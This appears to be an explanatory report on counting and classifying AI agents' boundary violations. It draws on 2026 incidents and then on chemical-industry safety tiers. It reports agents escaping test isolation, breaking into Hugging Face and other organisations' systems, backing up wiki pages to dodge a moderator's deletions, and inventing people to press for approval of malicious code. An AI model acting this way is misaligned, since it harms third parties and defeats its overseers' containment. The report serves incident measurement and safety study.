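# Counting and classifying boundary violations by AI agents across developers

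## What a boundary violation is and what a count of them needs

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a web browser, a terminal (a window for typing commands to a computer) or an email account. A chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one, while an agent asked to book a trip searches for flights, compares prices, fills in the forms and pays. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, describe agents as systems that accomplish tasks "by autonomously interacting with the world". A run is one execution of an agent on one task, from start to stop, and a transcript is the written record of a run.

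Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* that whoever deploys an agent decides how much work it completes between points of human involvement. The same model can ask before every step in one product and work unsupervised in another. The longer it works alone, the more important it is that it does only what it is allowed to do.

An agent's boundary is the limit of its authority, and a boundary violation is an action directed at something outside that limit. A violation is "blocked" if a barrier stops it and "completed" if it takes effect. In 2026, developers and outside testers began publishing very different counts of these events. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by a nonprofit that tests AI models, listed 44. In *Scoop*, Mills (2026) reported for the news site Axios that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating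 tens of thousands. Both figures can be right because they measure different things.

### Three kinds of boundary

The plainest kind of boundary is a technical barrier, such as a password, a permission setting or a firewall. For example, an agent sorting a company's invoices might try to open the payroll folder, and the file system would refuse because the agent's account has no permission to read it. There is little to dispute afterwards about where the boundary was, because it is a setting on a machine.

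A boundary set by an explicit instruction holds only if the agent complies. For example, a manager tells an agent to draft replies to customers and leave the sending to her. The email account would still let the agent send them, and nothing would alert her if it did. Wang and colleagues describe a more serious case from July 2025, in which a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a founder's live database during a declared freeze on changes.

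An understood norm is a limit that nobody has stated because a sensible colleague would follow it without being told. *BARC-Bench* (Li, Luu and colleagues, 2026), a test of 110 simulated office tasks, gives the example of a meeting about an employee's resignation. The agent may create the calendar entry, but if it puts the reason for the meeting in an invitation title that the whole office can read, it reveals a resignation that was still private.

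Norms also make counting hard. Li and colleagues specified which actions would be unsafe in each task, then showed three human reviewers 300 attempts along with an AI judge's verdicts. Pairs of reviewers agreed 93.3% of the time on average. That is respectable for a benchmark, but if agents cross a line in one run out of a hundred, disagreement over seven verdicts in a hundred could make the count unreliable.

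Counting only breaches of technical barriers would be simpler, but it would leave out many of the violations users report. *Babysitting AI Agents*, a 2026 study of user-reported failures, is a fair guide to what people run into. It has 498 reports of agents acting outside the intended scope of the task and 276 of agents taking consequential steps without asking, but only 88 of agents bypassing or disabling security controls.

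Definitions also differ in whose idea of the boundary they use. In *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, Bouke (2026) has the operator or the environment define a "sanctioned set" of resources, and counts an action addressed to anything outside it as an out-of-scope attempt "regardless of intent". Wang and colleagues count an agent as crossing the boundary when it goes beyond what users understood they had delegated. METR asks how far beyond its intended scope the agent *knowingly* went.

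These definitions can classify the same event differently. For example, a user might click through a permission screen that gives an agent access to her whole mailbox, and the agent might then read her medical correspondence while looking for a receipt. Wang and colleagues would count this as a violation. Bouke probably would not, because the permission covers it. METR would want to check the transcript for evidence of the agent's reasoning. Bouke's definition is the easiest to apply from logs alone, and it leaves motive to be established separately afterwards.

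### Errors, misuse and attacks

Agents make many errors that violate no boundary, such as adding up a column incorrectly. Ezell and colleagues classify such failures as cognitive errors, meaning flaws in how an agent observes, understands, decides or executes. But an error can also lead an agent to violate a boundary, as when it misreads a folder name and deletes another client's files. The two cases differ in what the action affected, so a count based only on causes will miss the second.

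Misuse by a human is different again. If a fraudster tells an agent to write phishing emails and it writes them, the agent has done what its user asked. The developer's usage policy forbids this, and one could call that policy a boundary too. But most people would say the wrong began with the fraudster, and a total that mixes such cases with agents exceeding their users' wishes would be hard to learn from.

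Attacks on the agent by outsiders are hard to classify. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text in a web page or an email, and the agent treats it as an instruction. The agent's next action may well fall outside the boundary, such as sending private files to a stranger. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes safety, which protects outsiders from the AI system, from security, which protects the system from malicious outsiders. A prompt injection is first a security failure, and investigators will want to know about the attacker, whereas a boundary violation in the narrower sense can happen without one.

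Sorting events this way changes the totals a good deal. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, collected 487 public records of agent-related events. The agent itself acted in 380 of them, the AI system was the target in 69, and a person acted on the system's output in 36. Counting just the safety failures in which no adversary supplied a trigger gives 92 records. Kumar and colleagues marked 113 records as debatable as to who or what had acted.

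### The choices behind a count

Suppose a company runs 40 copies of an agent on a programming task and forbids them to contact a particular server owned by another firm. Over an afternoon, the copies send 300 requests to that server, and every copy sends at least one. A firewall blocks 290 of the requests but lets 10 through because of a gap in its rules. The logs are complete and undisputed.

The same log can give several correct counts, depending on what is counted. It contains 300 attempted actions, 10 completed violations, and 40 runs in which an agent tried to cross the boundary. If the whole afternoon is treated as a single event, the count is 1. A count of zero could also be justified if the ten completed requests fetched only public pages and the company records only events that did harm.

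That last answer depends on which events qualify. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose definitions many AI databases follow, uses "incident" only for events that led to harm and "hazard" for those that plausibly could. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, applies this rule strictly and excludes any news event in which no harm occurred. The same rule would keep 184 of the 487 records in Kumar and colleagues' registry. Developers reporting on their own agents tend to use "incident" more loosely, for one or more related violations grouped and reported as a single event, with or without harm. This looser sense is the one that fits the 2026 counts.

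Counting only harmful events leaves out near misses, which caused no harm but could have under slightly different conditions. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, argues that many near misses fall below the threshold for formal reporting and should be shared through voluntary channels. Near misses overlap with blocked attempts but are a separate category. If the forbidden server holds only public pages, none of the 290 blocked requests came close to harming anyone. But if it accepts commands to delete customer records, the ten requests that got through may all be near misses.

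A count also needs a unit. Counting actions or runs is mechanical, but counting incidents requires a rule for which events belong together, and the rules differ. *Whose Risks Count?* treats one continuous episode as one incident and keeps records separate when it is unclear whether they describe the same one, because a missed merge leaves a duplicate while a wrong merge erases an incident. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which gathers reports from social media posts, looks for matching dates, products and details, and separates reports whose dates span more than 60 days. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) notes that the European Union's rules for digital resilience in finance, known as DORA, instead require firms to combine related incidents that share a root cause.

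If the 40 copies try again three months later because nobody corrected the badly worded task that first sent them to the server, grouping the attempts by date gives two incidents, while grouping them by root cause still gives one.

The choice of unit can even reverse a ranking. Li and colleagues gave each model five attempts at every task. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had no violations in any of the five attempts on 23.6% of tasks, against 9.1% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, so Gemini looks safer. But if the same runs are scored by the share of tasks with at least one attempt without a violation, DeepSeek leads by 51.8% to 46.4%.

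Even with the unit fixed as the single request, the total in the invented case is 10 or 300, depending on whether blocked attempts count. If they are left out, the company can bring its total to zero by repairing its firewall, while the agents behave exactly as before. Counting them can inflate the total, because software retries refused requests. Some of the 290 may be repeats of the same attempt, and a firewall that had let the first request through might have produced a much shorter log. Bouke notes more generally that an agent's tendency to make an out-of-scope attempt depends partly on the feedback and earlier blocks it meets. The remedy is to record both numbers. Of the 102 agent-safety evaluations that Bouke audited, only 23 even partly distinguished blocked attempts from completed ones.

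A count also needs a measure of severity. A severity tier is a class of events with fixed thresholds, so that different reporters put the same event in the same class. Reporters have to group related events before grading them, because a group can be more severe than any single event in it. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* gives an example that doesn't involve agents. At its peak, the AI system Grok generated about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. Each image alone might rate 2 or 3 for severity, while the pattern as a whole might rate 4 or 5. Similarly, ten harmless page requests could count as ten trivial violations or as one moderately serious probe of another firm's server.

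A count also needs a measure of exposure, the number of opportunities for a violation, which is the denominator of a rate. The forbidden server's logs alone cannot show whether 40 offending copies came from a total of 40, which would be alarming, or from 4,000, which would be a rate of 1%. Mills makes the same point about the developers' large totals, noting that with hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, even a small percentage of misbehaviour can add up to tens of thousands of incidents.

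Exposure also affects the chance of at least one violation. If each run has probability *F* of a completed violation, and *N* runs are independent, Bouke gives this chance as 1 − (1 − *F*)^*N*. With *F* at 1% and 40 copies, it is about 33%. The copies in the example are hardly independent, since they share a task, a model and a gap in the firewall. Without independence, the chance could be anywhere between 1% and 40%. A company that runs more copies should expect more violations even if each copy is as well behaved as before.

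Finally, one organization has to be responsible for counting the event. The developer trained the model, the company wrote the task and left the gap in the firewall, and a third firm owns the server. If the developer and the company both publish totals, the event may appear in neither total, or in both, in which case anyone who adds them together will count it twice.

The same issues arise in real cases. The *Incident Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a July 2026 cyber test that can be counted as one security incident, as 10 runs out of 122, or as 19 actions. The models involved came from two developers.

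There are four main views on how to make these choices. The first, borrowed from chemical process safety, is to classify events by their consequences, with fixed thresholds for each tier. The second, found in METR's catalogue, is to classify them by what the agent knowingly did, including what it did to avoid detection. Bouke's work fits the third view, that a count is meaningful only as a rate per opportunity, with a stated denominator. Investigators who hold the fourth view would rather study individual cases closely than compare totals. Kumar and colleagues take a similar position, offering their registry for retrieving cases and warning against estimating failure rates from it.

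## What developers and testers reported in 2026

The best-documented violations of 2026 happened during cybersecurity tests. In the usual format, called capture-the-flag, a tester hides secret information (the "flag") on a simulated network and tells the agent to break in and find it. Testers want to learn the most a model can do, so they often switch off filters that would block such work in the commercial product. The agent is allowed to attack the simulated target but not anyone else's computers.

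### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, gave the first account of the year's best-known incident. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that AI agents had broken into part of its production systems over a weekend and reached some internal datasets and credentials. The company didn't know whose agents they were, but it had a log of their actions with more than 17,000 events.

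Five days later OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had been running ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can find and exploit software flaws, on an unreleased research model and on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents were not supposed to have internet access, but from 8 July some of them reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems while looking for material that would help them pass the test. OpenAI found that they had run code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

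Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents that had found one another on an improvised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them went on to join the attack. The three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits, spent six days on OpenAI's premises.

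So the same event can be counted as 1 incident, 41 servers, 700 agents, 1,200 agents, 17,000 logged events or 70,000 messages. The two counts of agents refer to different boundaries. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, so posting on the board was already a violation, and attacking an outside company was a second and much worse one. The count of 700 leaves out about 500 agents that broke only the first rule, and the count of 1,200 includes them but doesn't distinguish a request for help with a task from a break-in.

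The counts also cover different periods. Wijk and colleagues concentrated on 7 to 13 July, within a window OpenAI had set. The Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) complained in a letter to the company that one week of data was too little. OpenAI's chronology begins on 8 May, with episodes that might have served as warnings, and ends on 19 July, when agents took control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure.

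OpenAI concluded that the attacks on its own systems did not contribute to the break-in at Hugging Face. Counting by target therefore gives two incidents, but counting by root cause might give one, because on 19 July agents running a third model regained access with material the earlier agents had left behind.

Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on the test, which gives a rough denominator. If there were between 20,000 and 100,000 agents, about 1% to 6% of them joined the message board. But most agents probably had little reason to look for one. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI reported that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. If OpenAI spread its agents evenly over the tasks, and the tasks discussed roughly match those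 assigned to the agents who joined, then agents with an unsolved task joined at about four times the overall rate.

Failed attempts are harder to count. OpenAI writes that the agents also tried "a variety of other unsuccessful exploitation activities", a phrase that doesn't specify how many attempts they made.

Numbers also changed as people repeated them. In *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), Axios reported "thousands" of agents on the message board, where Wijk and colleagues had counted about 1,200. Hugging Face itself wrote of "tens of thousands of automated actions" in the same sentence as its log of 17,000 events. On 30 July, in *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026), eSecurity Planet reported that OpenAI had admitted the agents also used four accounts on four other services. This raised the count of affected services from one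 to five in nine days, with no new activity by the agents.

### The wiki episode and OpenAI's log review

The next count came from a website's edit history. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reported that a team led by a group called the Nightingale Collective had found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, so the researchers were unlikely to mistake human posts for the agents'. The letter from Senator Blumenthal's office gave the total as nearly 20,000 posts.

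The agents had been using the wiki to swap information about their tasks. When a moderator began deleting pages in alphabetical order, one agent made a backup whose name began with "ZZZ", according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026).

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI publicly confirmed the episode only after Reuters had written about it. OpenAI then described it as misalignment, meaning a failure to follow human intentions, and said it was similar to cases the company had already disclosed. It also argued that the AI industry has no standard for disclosing such behaviour and, according to SiliconANGLE, promised to publish its own framework within weeks.

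OpenAI was right that a standard was missing. But it also argued that a new episode needs no announcement if it resembles an old one. Under that rule, the public total is a count of kinds of behaviour, and it doesn't rise when a behaviour recurs.

Two days after its first story, Fortune (2026) reported that outside researchers had traced the agents to 12 more websites. On a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, the agents made nearly 30 edits between May and July. On some simple text-sharing sites, they exchanged more than 100 messages about a task involving cancer statistics in Iowa. They also requested a single news page on Vanderbilt University's website tens of thousands of times.

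The agents sent far more requests to the Vanderbilt page than to the others. But anyone may open a university news page, and the more serious problem there was a side effect of the requests, which wrote one user's access key into a log that anybody could read. Counting sites instead of requests gives the teacher's wiki and the university equal weight, which is crude but may be closer to how much each one matters.

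Around the start of August, Calcalistech carried a Reuters story in which three sources said OpenAI was reviewing its logs from earlier in the year and had already found more incidents. Reuters could not establish how many. TechSpot reported that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations of "misaligned agent activity" by 26 September and expected to notify more.

The number of organizations notified is another measure, and it is hard to convert into the others because one run can involve a dozen organizations and a thousand runs can involve the same one. A notice also doesn't prove a break-in, because OpenAI also sends one when it can't tell whether the information an agent reached was meant to be public.

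The Australian cases are a reason not to read OpenAI's notices to over 100 organizations as evidence of over 100 break-ins. Zahn reports in *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents* that four Australian government bodies received notices. The only unauthorized access there that TechSpot lists as confirmed was to a Medicare statistics portal, where an agent researching public spending on medicines got around the site's restrictions in June. The agents' dealings with several other Australian government sites involved public information. One confirmed case in four may not be typical of the rest of the list.

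Some of the activity under review may not fit every definition of a violation. According to Prokerala's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026), OpenAI said that in some cases models had used the internet in unintended ways "or, in retrospect, did not have the ideal restrictions applied". Bouke's definition depends on what the operator or the environment had sanctioned, so an agent stayed inside its boundary if its operator only later wished it had forbidden the action. The same agent may well have crossed a boundary under a definition based on what people understood they had delegated.

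The review also doesn't give the number of runs it covered, so its total can't be turned into a rate. TechSpot reports only the scale of the search: OpenAI was using roughly 7,000 graphics processors to search about 50 petabytes of records, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. Zahn notes that the activity took place in training and testing, so the total doesn't measure how agents behave when customers use them. OpenAI had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face incident, though in September it paused training of its most powerful models after another containment failure.

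### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted Anthropic to search its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported three incidents involving six of the 141,006 runs in which Anthropic's Claude models could have reached the internet, or about one run in 23,500.

All six runs took place in tests built by Irregular, a company that evaluates models for several developers. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. In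 the last, an internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets online and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

Anthropic groups these runs by victim, so four attacks on the same company count as one incident. Grouping by root cause would have given a single incident, because all six runs stemmed from the same kind of misconfiguration. Counting attempts would have raised the total. Under Bouke's definition, every outside machine that the research model scanned could qualify as an out-of-scope attempt, which would give about 9,000 attempts from one run.

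The first search missed some tests. In a later assessment, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems during another test by the same partner. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This wider search found the same four incidents and no others "of similar or worse severity".

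The four incidents occurred in seven runs out of 481 million transcripts, or about one in 69 million. The apparent rate fell nearly 3,000-fold from one in 23,500 because Anthropic had added transcripts from training, from tests unrelated to cybersecurity, and from subagents (helper agents given part of a task by a main agent), not because the agents behaved better. In few of the added transcripts can an agent have been as tempted to cross a boundary as when it was told to break into a company and the internet connection was left open. For anyone planning another cybersecurity test, one in 23,500 is the more useful figure, even though the search behind it was incomplete.

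The count of four covers only events of "similar or worse severity" compared with the incidents Anthropic already knew about. Milder violations could be common in the 481 million transcripts without changing the total.

The length of the runs also complicates the rate. Anthropic puts each of the seven runs at roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. A 34-hour run offers far more chances to cross a boundary than a ten-minute run, but each adds one to the denominator. If most of the other runs were short, a rate per hour of work would look different, and possibly less reassuring.

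Anthropic has also changed its view of the causes. In July it thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, but it has since found the models' own reasoning at fault. An advantage of counting what the agents reached is that the count did not depend on this judgement.

### The UK government's test

The agents in AISI's test, unlike those in Anthropic's, were intentionally given internet access so that they could download tools, and no technical barrier kept them from reaching outside systems. According to OpenAI's notice about the test (2026), the instructions named the simulated networks that the agents could attack and listed some systems as off limits, but did not spell out how the agents could use the open internet. The boundary therefore depended partly on these instructions and partly on norms that the agents were expected to understand.

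AISI counted 19 actions in 10 of 122 runs, but the overall rate of 8% does not represent any of the seven models well. AISI attributes 17 of the actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two, both from the same run, to GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 therefore had violations in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35 (3%). The other five models had no recorded violations in a combined 44 runs.

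These are some of the most informative figures of the year, because the models faced similar tasks under the same tester and the denominator is exact. They are still a weak basis for comparing models, because the runs influenced one another. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. The first action by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol began with an access token that another developer's agent had left in public. If that agent had removed the token, GPT-5.6 Sol might have had only one action counted against it.

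Deciding what counts as one "action" also took some judgement. OpenAI describes that first action as reusing the token, trying to get around account-recovery checks and request limits, and registering accounts with outside providers. The same behaviour would probably have filled many lines in Hugging Face's log. AISI says its 19 actions were not separate incidents and came mostly from one sustained effort by a single agent. The gap between AISI's count of 19 and Hugging Face's 17,000 is therefore partly due to how finely each divided the record.

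AISI included attempts that failed. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press for its approval, but a human maintainer rejected it. AISI found no real-world harm from any of the 19 actions, so a database that includes only harmful events would record none of them. That would describe the test poorly, because AISI reported that the margin between failure and success was sometimes narrow.

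### Overlapping reports from OpenAI and Meta

OpenAI's notice covered a second incident, which Irregular reported to OpenAI on 29 July. An OpenAI model broke into a real website because the fictional target's name matched a real domain and the test environment was mistakenly connected to the internet. Anthropic's four Opus 4.7 runs went wrong in much the same way. OpenAI adds that Irregular knew of related incidents at other developers from the same environment.

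Meta made a similar disclosure in early August. A model it was developing had hacked a third party's system after an independent testing company misconfigured the model's internet access, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on the website of U.S. Representative Lieu's office.

Anyone who adds up the developers' announcements will count OpenAI's incident with Irregular and Anthropic's separately. That is reasonable for counting victims, but a tally of mistakes in test design may then count one mistake several times.

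Adding the figures from AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic would count some actions from AISI's test twice. AISI's total includes all 19 actions, and OpenAI reports its two again. Anthropic's share would be counted only once, because Anthropic leaves the test out of its four incidents and plans to assess it separately.

### How a few dozen and tens of thousands can both be true

The main counts differ in nearly every respect that matters for a comparison. The last row is Mills's report for Axios.

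| Reporter | Period | Setting | Unit | Count | Stated exposure | Blocked attempts included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | July 2026 | Test | Logged event | Over 17,000 | None | Not separated |
| Wijk and colleagues | 7–13 July 2026 | Test | Agent | About 1,200 on the message board, 700 of them in the attack | Tens of thousands of agents | Yes, an agent counts if it took part |
| Wijk and colleagues | 7–13 July 2026 | Test | Message or file | Over 70,000 | Tens of thousands of agents | No, only what the agents posted |
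| SiliconANGLE, on DSEwiki | Reported September 2026 | Public website | Post | About 17,000 | No number of runs; about 20 edits in the previous decade | No, only posts that appeared |
| TechSpot, on OpenAI's log review | Notices up to 26 September 2026 | Training and test | Organization notified | Over 100 | About 50 petabytes of records | Unclear |
| Anthropic, first search | Incidents from April 2026 | Test | Incident (run) | 3 (6) | 141,006 runs | No, only access gained |
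| Anthropic, wider search | Incidents from January 2026 | Test; search also covered training | Incident (run) | 4 (7) | 481 million transcripts | No, only access gained |
| AISI | 25–28 July 2026 | Test | Action (run) | 19 (10) | 122 runs | Yes |
| Mills, for Axios | September 2026 | Test | Episode under investigation | Tens of thousands | Hundreds of thousands of runs or more | Unclear |

A developer could accurately report two dozen incidents and tens of thousands of episodes under review in the same week, because an episode under review is only a candidate incident. Midway through its wider search, Anthropic had 9.2 million transcripts waiting for a second look, and when the search ended, it had four incidents. The first pass had flagged transcripts merely for containing something like a web address.

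The choice of unit can produce the same gap in counts even when the facts are clear. The Hugging Face incident produced 17,000 logged events, and the wiki episode produced about as many posts. The two episodes could be counted as two incidents or as tens of thousands of events and posts.

The threshold for severity explains much of the remaining difference. As Mills noted, rare misbehaviour adds up, and at a rate of 1%, 2 million runs would produce 20,000 episodes. If serious break-ins occurred at the rate found in Anthropic's first search, one run in 23,500, about 85 of those 2 million runs would include one. Grouping these by victim, as Anthropic did with its own, might give around 40 incidents.

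## The view that violations should be classified by consequence, as chemical plants do

Differences in severity thresholds explain much of the gap between counts of a few dozen incidents and tens of thousands, and so far each AI developer has set its own threshold. The chemical and oil-refining industries once had a similar problem. Every plant has many small leaks and very few disasters, so a company could look safe or dangerous depending on how severe an incident had to be before it counted. The two industries eventually agreed on fixed thresholds, and competing companies now count leaks, fires and explosions the same way.

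This approach would classify an AI agent's violation by its effects, such as how many computers the agent broke into, how much private data it copied and how much the damage cost. Investigators would not need the transcript or a theory of what the agent was trying to do. The owner of an affected system could often check the classification, because much of the evidence is on the owner's machines. If the thresholds are set in advance, a developer can't decide afterwards that an embarrassing event was too small to count.

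Severe events are also harder to overlook than minor ones. A developer that searches its logs carefully will find far more blocked requests than one that barely looks, but both are likely to hear about an agent that shut down a hospital's computers. A count of severe events should therefore depend less on how hard each developer searched than a count of minor ones.

### How the chemical industry agreed on a count

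In March 2005, an explosion and fire at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers and injured 180 people. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigates chemical accidents, found that BP and its industry had been judging safety mainly by slips, trips and falls, according to *CSB gives petroleum institute a passing grade on safety indicators* (2012), an article in the workplace-safety magazine ISHN. Those numbers can improve while the risk of an explosion grows, because measures that prevent falls, such as better handrails, don't keep pipes from corroding.

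The industry already had a measure of chemical accidents. Since the mid-1990s, many U.S. companies had counted releases above the quantities in a federal list of hazardous substances, along with events that caused serious injury or more than $25,000 in damage. But the National Research Council's *Identification and Use of Process Safety Metrics* (2011) explains that this measure was never accepted widely enough to serve as a benchmark. Companies doubted that the listed quantities of different chemicals were equally risky, some chemicals were missing from the list, and firms abroad had little reason to adopt a metric tied to a U.S. regulation.

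The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an industry-backed body within the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, began work on a replacement in 2006. Interest grew after the CSB and an independent panel on BP's refineries called for better measures, and CCPS published its recommended metrics in December 2007. The CSB also asked the American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's trade association, to develop a formal national standard with the United Steelworkers union. The union later withdrew, complaining that the committee's membership was unbalanced. API published the standard, Recommended Practice 754, in 2010 and kept most of the CCPS definitions. The third edition came out in August 2021.

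The agreement came roughly five years after a disaster. An earlier metric had been in use for over a decade without persuading people. AI developers are perhaps nearer to where the chemical industry was in the mid-1990s. They publish numbers that few outsiders would accept as a benchmark.

### The four tiers

Chemical plants count losses of primary containment, which are unplanned or uncontrolled releases of material from the tank, pipe or other equipment meant to hold it. CCPS's *Process Safety Metrics Guide for Leading and Lagging Indicators* (2022) includes releases of steam and compressed air, since these can injure people too. A leak from one closed system into another doesn't count, because the material has not escaped. A release also doesn't count if an operator deliberately drains a vessel into a system designed to receive the contents.

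A release belongs in Tier 1 if it has any of several serious consequences, such as an injury that keeps an employee or contractor off work, a hospital admission for an outsider, an official evacuation of the community, or a fire or explosion with a direct cost of at least $100,000. Tier 2 covers lesser consequences, such as an injury that needs more than first aid or a fire that costs between $2,500 and $100,000.

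Many releases hurt nobody and never catch fire. For these, the tier depends on how much material escapes within any one hour, and the thresholds are lower for more dangerous materials. These are some of the thresholds for outdoor releases:

| Material | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gases and vapours in the most toxic class | 5 kg | 0.5 kg |
| Flammable gases | 500 kg | 50 kg |
| Liquids that ignite easily (flash point below 23 °C, boiling point above 35 °C) | 1,000 kg | 100 kg |
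| Less easily ignited liquids (flash point from 23 to 60 °C) | 2,000 kg | 200 kg |
| Strong acids and bases | None | 1,000 kg |

The flash point is the lowest temperature at which a liquid's vapour will ignite. Indoors, where people are closer and gas can build up, the Tier 1 thresholds are a tenth of their outdoor levels and the Tier 2 thresholds are half.

Tier 3 consists mostly of near misses and challenges to safety systems. For example, a relief valve might open because pressure in a vessel is too high, or an inspector might find that a pipe wall has worn too thin. CCPS's examples include a snow plough that grazed a gas line and a rupture disk (a plate designed to burst under pressure) installed with its shipping cover still on. Tier 3 also includes releases too small for Tier 2.

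Tier 4 measures how well a plant maintains its safeguards. A manager might track the share of safety-critical inspections that staff complete on time, or the number of overdue repairs.

Engineers call Tiers 1 and 2 lagging indicators, because they count losses that have already happened. Tier 4 consists of leading indicators, which measure the state of the safeguards before a loss. Tier 3 is in between, because a near miss is a past event but many companies treat a rise in near misses as a warning.

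### Classifying one release

In one of CCPS's worked examples, a storage tank with a faulty gauge overflows. Within minutes, about 7,000 kg of liquid runs into the dike, a low wall around the tank that catches spills. Nobody is hurt and nothing catches fire.

The liquid escaped from the tank unintentionally, so this is a loss of primary containment. Because there was no injury, evacuation or fire, the tier depends on the quantity released. The liquid has a flash point below 23 °C and boils above 35 °C, which gives it a Tier 1 threshold of 1,000 kg. Seven times that amount escaped in less than an hour, so the spill is a Tier 1 event. A release of between 100 and 1,000 kg would have been Tier 2.

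A spill stays in the same tier even if a dike catches it. CCPS reasons that even a contained Tier 1 release is evidence of weaknesses in several layers of protection. This is a useful precedent for AI agents, because a developer might otherwise argue that a break-in doesn't count if the victim's security team stopped it quickly.

The dike does affect the severity score. A Tier 1 event can score 1, 3, 9 or 27 points in each of five categories, for a maximum of 135: human health, fire damage, quantity released, disruption to the community and environmental harm. Without a dike, this spill would score three points for quantity, because 7,000 kg is between three and nine times the threshold. With the dike, it scores none for quantity unless at least 1,000 kg evaporates.

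Fixed rules can give odd results. In another of CCPS's examples, 800 kg of flammable gas escapes from a pipe and catches fire, causing $3,500 in damage. This is only a Tier 2 event, because once a release ignites, its tier depends solely on the cost of the damage, on the theory that the fire has shown how much harm the release could do. If the same gas had drifted away within an hour without igniting, the release would have been Tier 1, since the threshold is 500 kg.

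A panel of experts might well rank those two events the other way round, but its members might also disagree with each other, or change their minds when the company involved was their own employer. CCPS accepts some strange rankings because it wants different trained people who measure the same event to get the same result.

### From a count to a comparison

A large company usually has more releases than a small one, so the industry divides the number of events by the hours that employees and contractors worked. It then multiplies by 200,000, roughly the number of hours 100 full-time employees work in a year. If the tank overflow was the only Tier 1 event in a year at a site with a million work hours, the site's Tier 1 rate for that year is 0.2.

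Work hours are an imperfect measure of exposure. A highly automated refinery can process a lot of oil with few workers, which makes its rate look worse. The American Petroleum Institute's *Guide to Reporting Process Safety Events* explains that API considered alternatives such as throughput, but chose hours to balance available data, relevance to harm and use across different kinds of plant. Companies also already recorded hours to calculate injury rates.

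Companies can calculate a severity rate in the same way, using points instead of events. API warns that a higher score does not mean an event was "worse". The death of one employee and a fire that causes $10 million in damage each score nine points. The points are useful for separating a small Tier 1 event from a huge one, but few people would accept the equivalence they imply between deaths and dollars.

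Only Tiers 1 and 2 are meant for public reporting across the industry, according to the American Petroleum Institute's *Recommended Practice 754* page. The main reason is that near misses and safeguards differ too much between plants. One refinery may have a thousand relief valves and another fifty, and each sets its own operating limits. A public ranking by near misses would also create a bad incentive, because it would penalise the companies whose staff report the most. CCPS notes that when a company starts a near-miss programme, a rise in reports is at first a good sign, because staff have begun to notice and report problems.

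In 2012 the CSB rated API's response acceptable, but objected that Tier 1 and 2 events were too rare to guide improvement and that companies could keep the more useful leading indicators private. It also found that regulators and neighbours would not be able to judge individual sites from the public figures. The CSB's chairman observed that often only the lack of an ignition source keeps a reported release from becoming a catastrophe.

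Even the published tiers are comparable over time only while the thresholds stay the same. The 2021 revision moved outdoor spills of strong acids and bases out of Tier 1. A 3,000 kg spill of strong acid that would have been Tier 1 under the second edition is Tier 2 under the third. CCPS acknowledges that the change may reduce reported events without reducing the amount of acid companies spill. Anyone plotting a trend across 2021 would have to reclassify the older events first.

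### How existing AI schemes grade consequences

AI already has several severity scales, but none has thresholds this exact. The best known, set out in the OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024), separates incidents from hazards and grades each by severity. It has three levels for incidents (incident, serious incident and disaster) and two for hazards (hazard and serious hazard). A serious hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster, according to a summary by techUK, a British technology trade association.

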